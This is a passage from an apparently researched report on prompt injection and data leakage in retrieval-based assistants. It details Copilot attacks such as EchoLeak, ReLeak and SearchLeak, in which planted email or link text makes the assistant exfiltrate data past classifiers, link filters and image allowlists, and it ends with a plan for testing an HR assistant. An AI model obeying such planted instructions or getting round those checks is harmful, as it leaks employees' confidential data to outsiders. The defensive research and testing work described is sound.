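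Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models follow such text. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages they had found, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In plain text, the format closest to what a retrieval system usually stores, the rate was 3.9% overall and 8.0% for the smaller models. Converting a page to plain text removes instructions in its comments and headers, so in some of those runs the model may have had no instruction to follow. The models had no tools, so the experiment doesn't cover the third event.

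The counts can also be too low, because searches for known phrases miss instructions that use new wording or most other languages, and because a site can show an instruction only to visitors it identifies as AI agents. Page counts also don't measure how many assistants encounter the instructions, since a single popular page may reach more of them than thousands of obscure ones.

For the HR department, the more serious omission from a scan of Common Crawl is its applicants' CVs, which are stored in its own recruitment system and not on the public web. The department could run the same kind of search on those CVs, but someone would have to read the matches, since an applicant who works in security may list prompt injection among her skills.

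## Vulnerabilities reported in products in use

Vulnerability reports show whether planted instructions work on a few of the assistants that companies buy. A web scan can find such instructions but can't test them on an assistant. For each report, a researcher builds a complete attack, demonstrates it on the real product and tells the vendor, then usually waits for a fix before publishing. Most of the flaws described here have a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

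The best-documented cases concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The version for companies, Microsoft 365 Copilot, retrieves material from an employee's mailbox, files, shared sites and chats, using that employee's permissions. Outsiders can't ask it questions, but anyone who knows the employee's address can add to the corpus it searches by sending an email.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. They told Fortune (2025) that they had spent about three months reverse-engineering the product. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

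The attack starts when an employee receives an email from outside the company. When she later asks Copilot a question, it may retrieve part of that email along with her own documents. Text planted in the email makes Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the address of an image in its answer. When her browser loads the image, the request sends the information to the attacker. Security researchers call this "zero-click" because she doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything, although she does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

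Ravia made that more likely with a long email that the system would split into many passages, each presented as a guide to a different office subject, such as onboarding, leave of absence or common HR questions. An employee who asked about adoption leave might well have set off the attack. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he does not say how often.

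Four safeguards stood in the way, and all of them failed.

| Safeguard | Its purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| List of permitted image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | A permitted Microsoft Teams service passed the request on |
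| Source references | Show which documents an answer came from | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

The people who found the vulnerability developed the zero-click version in stages. Their first working attack needed the employee to click a link. They then used an image, which needed no click, but the browser blocked it from loading from an unknown server. They got around that restriction through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites, but the employee had to accept an invitation. The route through Teams removed that requirement.

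Companies combine safeguards in the hope that their effects will multiply. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But a link filter that doesn't recognise a certain kind of link will miss it every time, so once researchers had got past one safeguard, they could move on to the next. Combined safeguards held up well in Microsoft's email contest, but Aim's researchers were attacking a much larger product and could choose how to get data out of it.

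The employee's permissions gave no protection, because Copilot read only what she was allowed to read. Ravia calls the failure a scope violation, meaning that text from an untrusted outsider made the model use trusted internal data. Copilot acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's access on the outsider's behalf. Anything in the context could leak, including earlier messages in the chat and any files Copilot had fetched.

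Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak. According to Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the company first tried and failed to block the attack's pathways across the affected applications. It had a fix ready by April, but its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the final repair to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, and reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

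Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside email from internal documents in the model's context. They mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Such a restriction would have blocked EchoLeak at its entry point, but it would also make Copilot miss relevant information. An HR department could hardly exclude all outside messages, because job applications come from outside.

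Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability of its kind in a major AI application. Willison found it less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, since Ravia claims that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at the malicious material or tightly limited what could be stolen. EchoLeak had neither limitation, which brings it much closer to something a criminal could use against a company's staff.

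### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published ReLeak, a set of three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, which automated part of the work that had once taken months.

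All three attacks began as EchoLeak had, with an email that Copilot processed during an ordinary request. They differed in how the data left.

| Exit route | What sent the data out | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer (CVE-2026-124115) | Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched an address containing the data | 15 November |
| Generated document (CVE-2026-124132) | A background service visited a link inside the file | 11 November |
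| Code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501) | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server | 17 September |

The document route worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. It could also send data after the conversation had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, because Microsoft's services processed the saved file in the background. The code interpreter runs programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. Microsoft stated in its documentation that this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way round the block.

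The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to close the code route and about twelve to sixteen weeks to close the other two. Cato knew of no affected customers. It didn't demonstrate all three attacks together, but any one of them would have been enough to steal data.

The injection classifier failed again, for much the same reason as in 2025. Cato, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, says that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one worded as a routine business requirement. A classifier strict enough to catch this wording would raise many false alarms.

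TechRadar attributes the first exit to Teams, while Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico attribute it to Bing. Ravia's report shows that Microsoft already restricted image sources in 2025 and that EchoLeak bypassed the restriction, although TechRadar presents it as a response to EchoLeak. The image attack in ReLeak therefore bypassed an old defence again, not a new one.

### Closing one exit at a time

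The list of permitted image sources in Ravia's 2025 report had 29 distinct entries, including Bing. Some entries covered every address under a domain. In June 2026, SearchLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, sent data out through Bing. Within about two months, Cato reported another leak through Bing. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't identify the Bing feature involved, so Microsoft may have fixed one feature and overlooked another, or its first fix may have been incomplete.

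The list names the sites that may supply images, but its basic weakness is that a permitted site may also fetch other addresses on request. An attacker can use such a site as a relay, because the browser's restriction does not control what the site contacts. Microsoft would have to check every service on the list for this behaviour and check again whenever a service changed.

New features also create ways to leak data that a list of allowed image sources does not block. EchoLeak depended on links and images in an answer. By the time of ReLeak, Copilot could also leak data through the files it wrote and the code it ran.

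There is still a good case for closing exits as researchers find them. Each repair removes a proven route and keeps the product's features. Attackers also need more skill to find a new exit each time than to copy an old attack.

An attacker needs only one exit, so the vendor has to find and close every one. If a product has 20 possible exits and the vendor has an independent 95% chance of closing each one properly, the chance of closing all 20 is only about 36%. Cato's researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, but the same entry point and the same kind of exit have recurred, which supports the complaint.

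A general rule would do more than another repair to the list. For example, the application could refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote, and background services could ignore links in files the assistant generated. The vendor could also apply the rule David C relays and prevent a session that has read outside email from opening internal files. That would stop data theft even through undiscovered routes, if the session starts with nothing confidential in it. However, Copilot could no longer answer a customer's email with facts from an internal document.

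### Attacks that begin with a link

The security firm Varonis found three other attacks on Copilot, all of which began with a crafted link. When the user clicks the link, Copilot opens and runs text from it as if the user had typed it. These attacks are also prompt injections but, like the summarise buttons that Microsoft studied, they don't get their first instruction from a retrieved document.

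The first of the three, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Varonis told Microsoft about it in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that one click in the demonstration exposed the user's name, location and details from her chat history. The attack kept running after she closed the chat. Varonis's own account, *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026), describes it as bypassing company security controls entirely.

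SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) applied the same idea to Microsoft 365 Copilot and is the more serious of the two for an employer. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a chain of three weaknesses. Copilot's search page accepted text in the link as an instruction. The browser then loaded an image from the answer before Microsoft's output filter acted, and Bing relayed the request to the attacker's server. Because Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, the attack could reach emails, security codes, meeting details and files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious sites would probably have let it through.

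The filter failed because it made the answer safe only after the model had finished writing, but the application displayed the answer as the model wrote it. By the time the filter acted, the browser had already sent its request. An HR department's assistant that shows text word by word might have the same problem with any check on a finished answer.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and gave it its highest severity rating. Varonis doesn't mention whether anyone had used it in a real attack.

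CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which Varonis published in August 2026, is harder to classify. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of three flaws with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. One part of the chain began with a link and could expose what the user had told Copilot, as well as material from her email, files or calendar if she had connected them. Another part began with a web page. If the user asked Copilot to summarise the page, instructions in it could enter the assistant's permanent memory and influence later conversations, even if she changed her password.

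This second part is an indirect prompt injection whose effect outlasts the document that caused it. If an HR assistant had a similar memory, one CV could influence how it assessed every later applicant, even after the CV was deleted. A tester who starts a new conversation for each trial would miss this unless she also checked the memory.

Varonis developed the CoSnitch attack by repeatedly prompting Copilot. When Copilot refused a request, its refusals included reasons, which the researchers used to revise their next attempt. This is a practical version of the adaptive attacks that researchers run in laboratories. Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and later fixed it on its servers.

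Staff training might sometimes prevent link attacks, which require one careless click, but it can't prevent EchoLeak or ReLeak, where the employee only asks an ordinary question. Both kinds of attack need a way to get the data out once an instruction has reached the model. SearchLeak and ReLeak both used Bing for this, so one good restriction on outgoing requests would have helped against both.

### Permission failures without an attacker

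In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a fault in Copilot. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that Copilot could summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although data protection policies should have prevented it. The fault involved no hidden instruction or outsider, and Microsoft said it had fixed it.

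The emails were in users' own folders, so Microsoft's acknowledgement doesn't show that one employee could read another's mail. The failure was that the assistant processed material the company had told it not to process. A company may want that restriction even for emails the user wrote, since a summary can lose the confidential label and end up in a document that more people can read. There was no attacker and so no entry point, and the acknowledgement doesn't describe any data leaving the company.

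A test that only checks whether users can reach each other's files would miss this fault. The tester also needs documents that a user may open but the assistant may not use. In the HR department, these might include an officer's draft dismissal letter, which she can read and edit but which company policy bars the assistant from using.

The more common worry is that Copilot will find files that a company has shared too widely. Microsoft says Copilot reaches only data its user already has permission to view, but this does not protect a folder containing a redundancy plan if someone once gave it a public link. An employee who previously would have needed to know where to look can now come across the plan by asking Copilot about her own job.

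People Matters illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that her role is about to end. For real cases, the article relies on Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, who says he has seen many in which AI agents gave employees information they shouldn't have had. He names no companies and gives no numbers, and his firm sells protection for AI agents. His claim is plausible because wrong permissions are common, but it can't be used to estimate how often such leaks happen.

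Bargury recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive data, then concentrating on detecting exposures and reacting quickly. Monitoring would help with files that nobody knows are open. It would be a poor main defence for a redundancy plan, because detecting the exposure doesn't undo it once an employee has read the plan. Correcting the folder's permissions takes little work and prevents the disclosure.

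### Counting victims, flaws and products

A successful demonstration shows that an attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time, but not how often it would work. Neither Ravia nor Varonis reports how many attempts failed or how often the finished attack worked. An attack that succeeds once in 50 tries could produce the same convincing video as one that succeeds every time. Even a 1-in-50 success rate would be serious for an email that costs nothing to send, but a company choosing between two assistants would want to know how often the attack works on each.

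Reports can also confuse a vulnerability with an actual theft of data. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes SearchLeak as directly causing harm through unauthorised data exfiltration, but Varonis had reported a demonstration. A count of harmful events that included such entries would therefore include researchers' discoveries.

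No victims are known, but the statements supporting this vary in strength. For EchoLeak, Ravia cites confirmation from Microsoft, which could examine its own servers, that no customers were affected. For ReLeak, Cato said only that it wasn't aware of any victims. Victims might also not notice an attack. Reddy and Gujral point out that an employee hit by EchoLeak would see what looked like a broken image, with no mention of the email that caused it.

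The number of CVE entries is also a poor measure of how unsafe a product is, because two analysts could agree on all the facts about a product and still reach different totals. EchoLeak has one entry, although its finders described several versions of the attack. SearchLeak also has one, which covers three weaknesses used in sequence. ReLeak has three, because its single entry point led to three ways to get data out.

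This evidence is even less reliable for comparing products. Two research groups found EchoLeak, ReLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, all of which affect one vendor's assistants. Copilot is an obvious target because so many companies use it, and researchers who find flaws in it return with what they learned last time. Kundu reports a warning from researchers that other platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, could be vulnerable to the same class of attack. An assistant with no published flaws may be better built than Copilot, or it may be that nobody has yet spent three months looking for flaws in it.

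## Errors in labels, judges and reported success rates

Unlike most vulnerability reports, experiments on refusals, hidden instructions and leaks give a rate of success or failure. To calculate that rate, a person or a model has to decide what the right response to each question is, and then whether the system gave it. Mistakes in either decision can change the rate even if the system's responses stay the same.

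### Contexts wrongly labelled as unanswerable

To score refusals, a tester has to know whether the passages the system retrieved for each question contain the answer. Reading them all takes a lot of work, but many question sets list the documents that answer each question, and some researchers use those lists instead. If the system retrieved none of the listed documents, they label the context unanswerable and expect a refusal.

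The shortcut fails when an unlisted document also contains the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever missed the listed document but found another that contained the same explanation, word for word. A model that gave this explanation would have been right, but the shortcut would have counted its answer as a failure.

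They measured how often this happens on 858 questions from 211 conversations, using four retrievers that each returned five documents. The language model Phi-4 then read each question, a reference answer and the five documents, and judged whether the documents supported the core of the answer, only part of it or none of it.

| Retriever | Questions with no listed document retrieved | Share of those contexts that held the answer |
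|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, latest question only | 72% | 28% |
| Keyword search, with the conversation so far | 35% | 45% |
| Several expanded keyword searches combined | 23% | 68% |
| The same, plus vector search | 18% | 72% |

A better retriever misses the listed document less often. When it does miss, it has usually found another document close to the subject, and that document often contains the answer.

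Suppose an HR department tests an assistant that always answers when the retrieved passages contain the answer and always declines when they don't. The tester lists only handbook clauses as sources of the answers, but contract templates and the intranet repeat many of the same facts. The tester takes 100 questions for which the old retriever missed the listed clause. In 28 cases, the retrieved passages contain the answer anyway, so the assistant answers those questions and declines the other 72. The tester wrongly counts the 28 answers as missed refusals and records a missed refusal rate of 28%.

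The department then installs a better retriever, and the tester takes another 100 questions for which the search missed the listed clause. This time 72 of the contexts contain the answer. The assistant answers those 72 questions correctly, so its recorded missed refusal rate rises to 72%, although it made no errors in either test. An assistant that declined all 200 questions would have had a missed refusal rate of 0% in both tests.

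The shortcut can also lead a company to choose the wrong signal to warn that documents are insufficient. With the shortcut, the best signal was a search score that did not depend on what the documents said. With Phi-4's labels, an answering model's own estimate of whether it could answer did best, though its lead was not statistically significant with the two strongest retrievers. Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report. Replacing the shortcut with Phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them.

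Phi-4 might have counted a document as containing the answer just because it was on the right subject, so Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled 250 contexts, without seeing which retriever had produced them. Leaving out partial cases, the share of "unanswerable" contexts that lacked the answer fell from 68% with the weakest retriever to 10% with the strongest by Phi-4's labels, and from 70% to 21% by Opus 5.5's. In another check, a small Qwen model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when Phi-4 had labelled the answer as present, and only 23% to 30% when Phi-4 had labelled it as absent.

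The evidence for the trend is stronger than the evidence for its size. The judges agreed only moderately on individual contexts, all of them saw the reference answer, and no person checked the labels on this question set. The shortcut may also mislabel more contexts on this set than it would on most others. With the third retriever, the answer in 41% of the mislabelled contexts came from documents that the set's builders had included as decoys. On MTRAG, which has no such decoys and whose lists came from human annotators, the share of mislabelled contexts rose from 23% to about 40%.

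### Questions that the documents answer in part

An employee who is leaving might ask how much notice she must give, whether the company will pay her for unused holiday and whether she can keep her laptop. If the handbook covers only the first two, the right reply answers those two questions and declines to answer the third. Labelling the context as either sufficient or insufficient doesn't fit this case.

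In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part of a multi-part question separately. His pilot used five three-part questions about subjects such as immigration and university admission. He paired each question with six versions of a short reference text, which covered one, two or all three parts, making 30 cases. He put every case to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times, and Haiku also judged the responses.

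Without an instruction to stay within the text, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say when it didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

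These results are much better than those Foo and colleagues got from GPT-4o with a strict prompt. Mohammadi's models read one short text and didn't search, which probably made the gaps easier to notice.

The remaining fault was overstatement. One answer gave 6.5 as the required score, although the text said only that most programmes require it. Another was simply "no", although the text said only that many job sites prohibit bots. An HR assistant could make the same error by turning "managers normally approve requests" into a promise of approval. An employee who checked the answer would find the passage it came from, but might not notice that "normally" was missing.

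Overstatement is also hard to score. Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts each by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. He and the judge agreed on 28 of the first 30, but his rules didn't yet have a category for a correct answer with an unsupported addition. After he added one, they agreed on 18 of the next 30. With clearer rules, they agreed on 20 of the last 30, and most of the disagreements concerned this category.

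He then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same replies. The table gives the share of parts that each model handled correctly without the added instruction.

| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | 10 (1 to 19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | −2 (−11 to 8) |

Haiku's lead disappeared when Haiku was no longer the judge. Haiku may have scored its own replies too favourably, but it also scored Llama's leniently, and the data can't separate self-preference from general leniency. The evidence for the lead was already weak, since its interval barely excluded zero.

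Mohammadi wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels himself, and both judges come from Anthropic. The pilot's 30 cases are too few to establish how often models overstate their sources in general, but they give a clear example of a comparison whose result depended on the judge.

He also tested RAGAS, a common automatic measure of whether a reply stays faithful to its documents. It gave all 20 replies less than full marks, including five that he considered faultless. It counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a tester who used it to score refusals would penalise correct ones.

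### How far to rely on a model as judge

Researchers often defend a judging model by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure can be misleading. If 90% of an assistant's replies are acceptable, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time without finding a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that approves everything, both are 0.9, so κ is 0.

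Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of replies, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Part of that gap probably arises because raw agreement leaves out ties. A judge's rank on one test also poorly predicted its rank on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

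Asking a judge the same question twice doesn't expose a consistent bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts, but both clearly favoured replies in one position when comparing pairs. Different judges can also disagree even when each is fairly stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models chose the same reply on only 22 of 29 questions.

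The choice of judge can change the result far more for attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 replies to harmful requests. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the replies that people had labelled harmful, while three general-purpose models found between 6% and 65%. The attack success rate measured on the same replies could therefore differ about tenfold depending on which of those three models was the judge.

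Judges do much better when the attacker's goal is concrete. In *PISmith* (2026), a study of attacks on prompt injection defences, GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched those of two human annotators in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the planted instructions told the model to display a particular false error message, which is easy to spot in a reply. The four disagreements were partial or ambiguous successes that the judge had counted as full ones. If the goal is an email to a particular address, ordinary code can check the outgoing mail instead of a judge. Deciding whether an answer overstates a policy or is too vague to be useful still requires judgement.

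Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this independence as a separate part of reliability that researchers should measure. Kochergin and Konovalov also had four small models vote on each context. With the strongest retriever, the panel judged that only 2% of the "unanswerable" contexts lacked the answer, compared with 10% for Phi-4 and 21% for Opus 5.5. The small models were all too ready to judge that a context contained the answer, so voting did not correct this shared error.

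### What 118 studies of defences measured

Even with perfect labels and judges, a study can fail to measure what its readers care about. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu and colleagues searched for papers up to July 2026, read 824 in full and kept 118 that tested a defence for a retrieval system. Two annotators classified each paper by its main measured outcome, and a third settled disagreements.

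Only 21 of the 118 studies mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. That isn't always a fault, because tests of a defence against planted falsehoods should measure false answers, and 47 studies dealt with planted content or with tracing answers to their sources. It is a fault when a paper's claim is about confidentiality but its results measure something else, such as how often the system refuses.

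The attackers in these studies were mostly weak. Only 11 studies let the attacker send several queries and adapt each one to the replies, while another 51 allowed only one query. The documents were also often harmless. Wikipedia-based question sets were far more common than private emails or medical conversations. A low leak rate may therefore mean that there was little to leak, or that the attack would have failed even without a defence. In one study of clinical notes, the attack recovered almost nothing from the unprotected system.

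Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported worse protection. Researchers nearly always tested their own defences, and there are serious concerns about how 72 of the studies handled statistical uncertainty. Journals and authors may also be less likely to publish a failed defence. The 108 positive results are therefore weak evidence that a company installing one of these defences would get the same benefit.

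Liu and colleagues couldn't obtain 101 candidate papers for their survey. They estimate, from a sample of the papers they excluded, that they missed about 27 more, with a plausible range of 6 to 318. The annotators agreed well on each study's main outcome (κ = 0.87) but less well on which papers belonged in the survey (κ = 0.64). The survey records only one main outcome per paper, so the figure of 21 leaves out studies that measured disclosure as a secondary result.

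### Facts recovered without copied words

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a defence that stops copying protects the facts in a document. Their filter checked each reply and removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document. An automated attacker had three queries and could adapt each one to what the system had released, refused or removed.

For each document, people wrote three factual questions that the attacker never saw. A fact counted as recovered if the attacker's collected replies contained the answer. Copying meant reproducing at least 20 tokens in a row. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 40 documents, with 120 hidden facts in total.

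| Set-up | Documents with copied text | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, three queries | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Filter, one query | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Filter, two queries | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Filter, three queries | 0.0% | 48.3% |

The filter worked as its designers intended, but the attacker still recovered 58 of the 120 facts, compared with 72 without the filter. A test with one query would have found four facts. In an HR department, such a filter could stop the assistant from reproducing a sick note but still let it reveal the diagnosis and the dates of absence.

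The 48.3% figure has a 95% interval of about 37% to 61%. The rate was 62.7% for Wikipedia articles and 24.4% for scientific papers. The model may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from training, but memory probably explains only a small part of the result, because in a related test without the filter, having the document in the context raised the share of facts recovered by 43 percentage points.

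The filter looked better on Qwen3-8B when people rated a separate sample that used different prompts. They found that 6 of 18 unfiltered replies revealed a substantial part of the source, while none of the 18 filtered replies did. For Phi-4, the filter only reduced the number from 12 to 7. The experiment therefore shows that facts can leak without copied text, but not how often this happens in general.

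### Equal success rates for different events

Of the 118 studies, 61 report attack success rates or similar measures of interference, but "success" has several meanings across them. A 5% rate for one defence might therefore count quite different events from a 5% rate for another.

| What counts as a success | What 5% could mean for the HR assistant |
|---|---|
| The retriever returns a planted passage | The model may have ignored the passage every time |
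| The answer contains the attacker's false claim | Staff get a wrong policy in one targeted question out of 20 |
| The reply reveals personal data | One extraction attempt in 20 exposes someone's details |

A 0% rate in the second row is not evidence of confidentiality, because an assistant could resist every planted falsehood and still quote personnel files to anyone who asked. Rates within one study can also depend on which event is counted. According to an appendix to the survey, the 86.1% leak figure for post-filtering counts queries for which the retriever fetched an unauthorised passage. The figures for answers that contained leaked keywords are 41.3% and 29.5%, so some restricted text apparently did reach the model.

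*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must describe comparable quantities, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Its examples come from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a model comply with a harmful request. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. But the new method generated 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the older method generated only one. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded.

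Judging errors can break the second condition even when both tests use the same judge. If α is the true success rate, then

expected reported rate = (share of successes detected) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α)

Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed against each of two assistants. On the first assistant's replies, the judge detects 38 of the 50 successful attacks and wrongly counts 8 of the 50 failed attacks as successes, so the tester reports a 46% success rate. On the second assistant's replies, it detects 45 successful attacks and wrongly counts 15 failed ones, so the tester reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, and the assistants are equally vulnerable, but the second looks much worse. To catch this, the tester has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels separately for each assistant.

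## Planning a test of all three failures on one system

A company that tests its own HR assistant can avoid many of the labelling errors in published studies, because it can write the documents itself and so know which one contains each fact. The tester sets up an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model, prompt, retriever and filters as the real one. She fills it with documents about an invented company, creates test accounts, and redirects all outgoing email to a dummy mailbox, so that no real sick note can leak.

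### Rules and limits

Before running the test, the HR department needs rules precise enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the assistant broke one.

| Rule | What counts as a failure | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from documents the user may read | A policy, figure or denial that no passage in the context supports | A small share |
| Answer when those documents contain the answer | A refusal or an empty reply | A small share |
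| Ignore instructions in retrieved text | A reply that follows a planted instruction | A small share |
| Act only on the user's request | A search, email or outgoing request that a document prompted | None |
| Keep restricted documents out of the context | A restricted passage in the context, even if the reply doesn't use it | None |

The department should also define each "small share" as a percentage before the test, because it is tempting to call a result such as 8% acceptable after seeing it.

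OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, is equally strict about the last rule. According to its *AI security testing*, a retriever that returns unauthorised passages fails even if the model does not use them. In a system with post-filtering, the tester should apply this rule to the passages left after the filter.

### The same question with and without its answer

The tester writes 100 questions that the invented handbook answers, each from a different clause. She then makes two versions of the handbook, one without the clauses that answer the first 50 questions and one without the clauses that answer the other 50. Each question can then be answered from only one version, and neither version is so short that it looks odd.

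Unusual values make the replies easier to interpret. Suppose the invented company requires 23 days' notice. If the assistant says "23 days" when the clause is missing, another document probably still contains the fact, and the tester's "unanswerable" label is wrong. If it says "four weeks", it is guessing from what the model learned in training.

The results might look like this.

| | Declined without the clause | Answered without the clause |
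|---|---|---|
| **Answered with the clause** | 78 | 12 |
| **Declined with the clause** | 9 | 1 |

The missed refusal rate is 13% (12 + 1) and the unnecessary refusal rate is 10% (9 + 1). Separate sets of answerable and unanswerable questions could have given the same two rates, but they wouldn't show that the assistant distinguished the two situations for 78 of the 100 questions. The tester also has to check that the answers are correct, since an assistant that is given the clause and still states the wrong notice period has failed in another way.

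Deleting clauses tests only missing information. The set also needs some false premises, contradictory passages and questions that the handbook answers in part.

### Accounts and permissions

The tester next records who may read what.

| Documents | Employee | Manager | HR officer | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appraisals | No | Own team only | No | No |
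| Personnel files, sick notes, applications | No | No | Yes | No |
| Redundancy folder | No | No | No | Yes |

Each role needs an account, and managers need two, because testers can't tell from a single manager's account whether she can read another team's appraisals. Testers should also change the role of one more account during the test to see how long its old permissions last.

For each of the four roles, the tester picks 50 documents that the role is not allowed to read and asks about each in three ways. One question names the subject, one leaves out any project name, and one is written as if by a worried colleague who knows nothing about the file. That makes 4 × 50 × 3 = 600 probes.

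Each restricted document contains a unique nonsense word and an invented fact, such as a closure date. Redfox Security's *Testing multi-tenant AI applications for data leakage* recommends a distinct marker for each tenant, so that its appearance in another tenant's session proves a leak. But a paraphrase can leak the fact without the marker, so the tester should search for both, in the reply and in the passages in the model's context.

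She should also run the probes once with the permission filter switched off, which is safe on an isolated copy. If a question doesn't retrieve the restricted document even then, it can't test the filter, and she should rewrite it or leave it out of the final count.

Another check doesn't require judging the replies. The tester builds the index once with the redundancy folder and once without it, and asks the same questions each time from an employee's account. The passages in the context should be identical. Any difference breaks the requirement that files the employee cannot read have no effect on her output. The comparison also catches post-filtering that lets those files crowd handbook clauses out of the search results. Some vector indexes are approximate and vary slightly between builds, so the tester should first build the same corpus twice to see how much the passages change anyway.

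This test can't find errors in the company's real permissions, because it uses invented folders with tidy labels. The real folders may have ten years of accidental shares, so the company still has to check their labels separately.

### Planting markers by each route

The tester then lists every way that somebody outside the company can add text to the corpus.

| Route | Who can use it | What to vary |
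|---|---|---|
| CV upload | Any applicant | PDF and Word files, visible and hidden text |
| Email to the HR inbox | Anyone with the address | Message body, attachments, quoted replies |
| Reference form | A former employer | Each free-text field |
| Web pages the assistant searches | Anyone with a website | Visible text, hidden elements, image descriptions |

The shared drive belongs on the list too, because an insider can use it.

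OWASP advises testers to put the planted document through the real ingestion process, and to confirm that a search finds it before testing whether the model follows its instructions. Pasting the text into the prompt would skip the PDF reader, the upload screening and the splitting into passages. According to AppSec Labs' *RAG and context security testing*, such a test needs write access to an indexed source, a second account to ask the question, an index that the tester can rebuild, and the operator's agreement.

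Each planted document should look like a normal one. A test CV, for example, has a plausible job history and one sentence instructing the assistant to add a nonsense word to its reply. The word is different for each route. The tester uses an HR officer's account and asks only about the job history. If she asked about the instruction, an accurate summary might contain the word and look like a failure.

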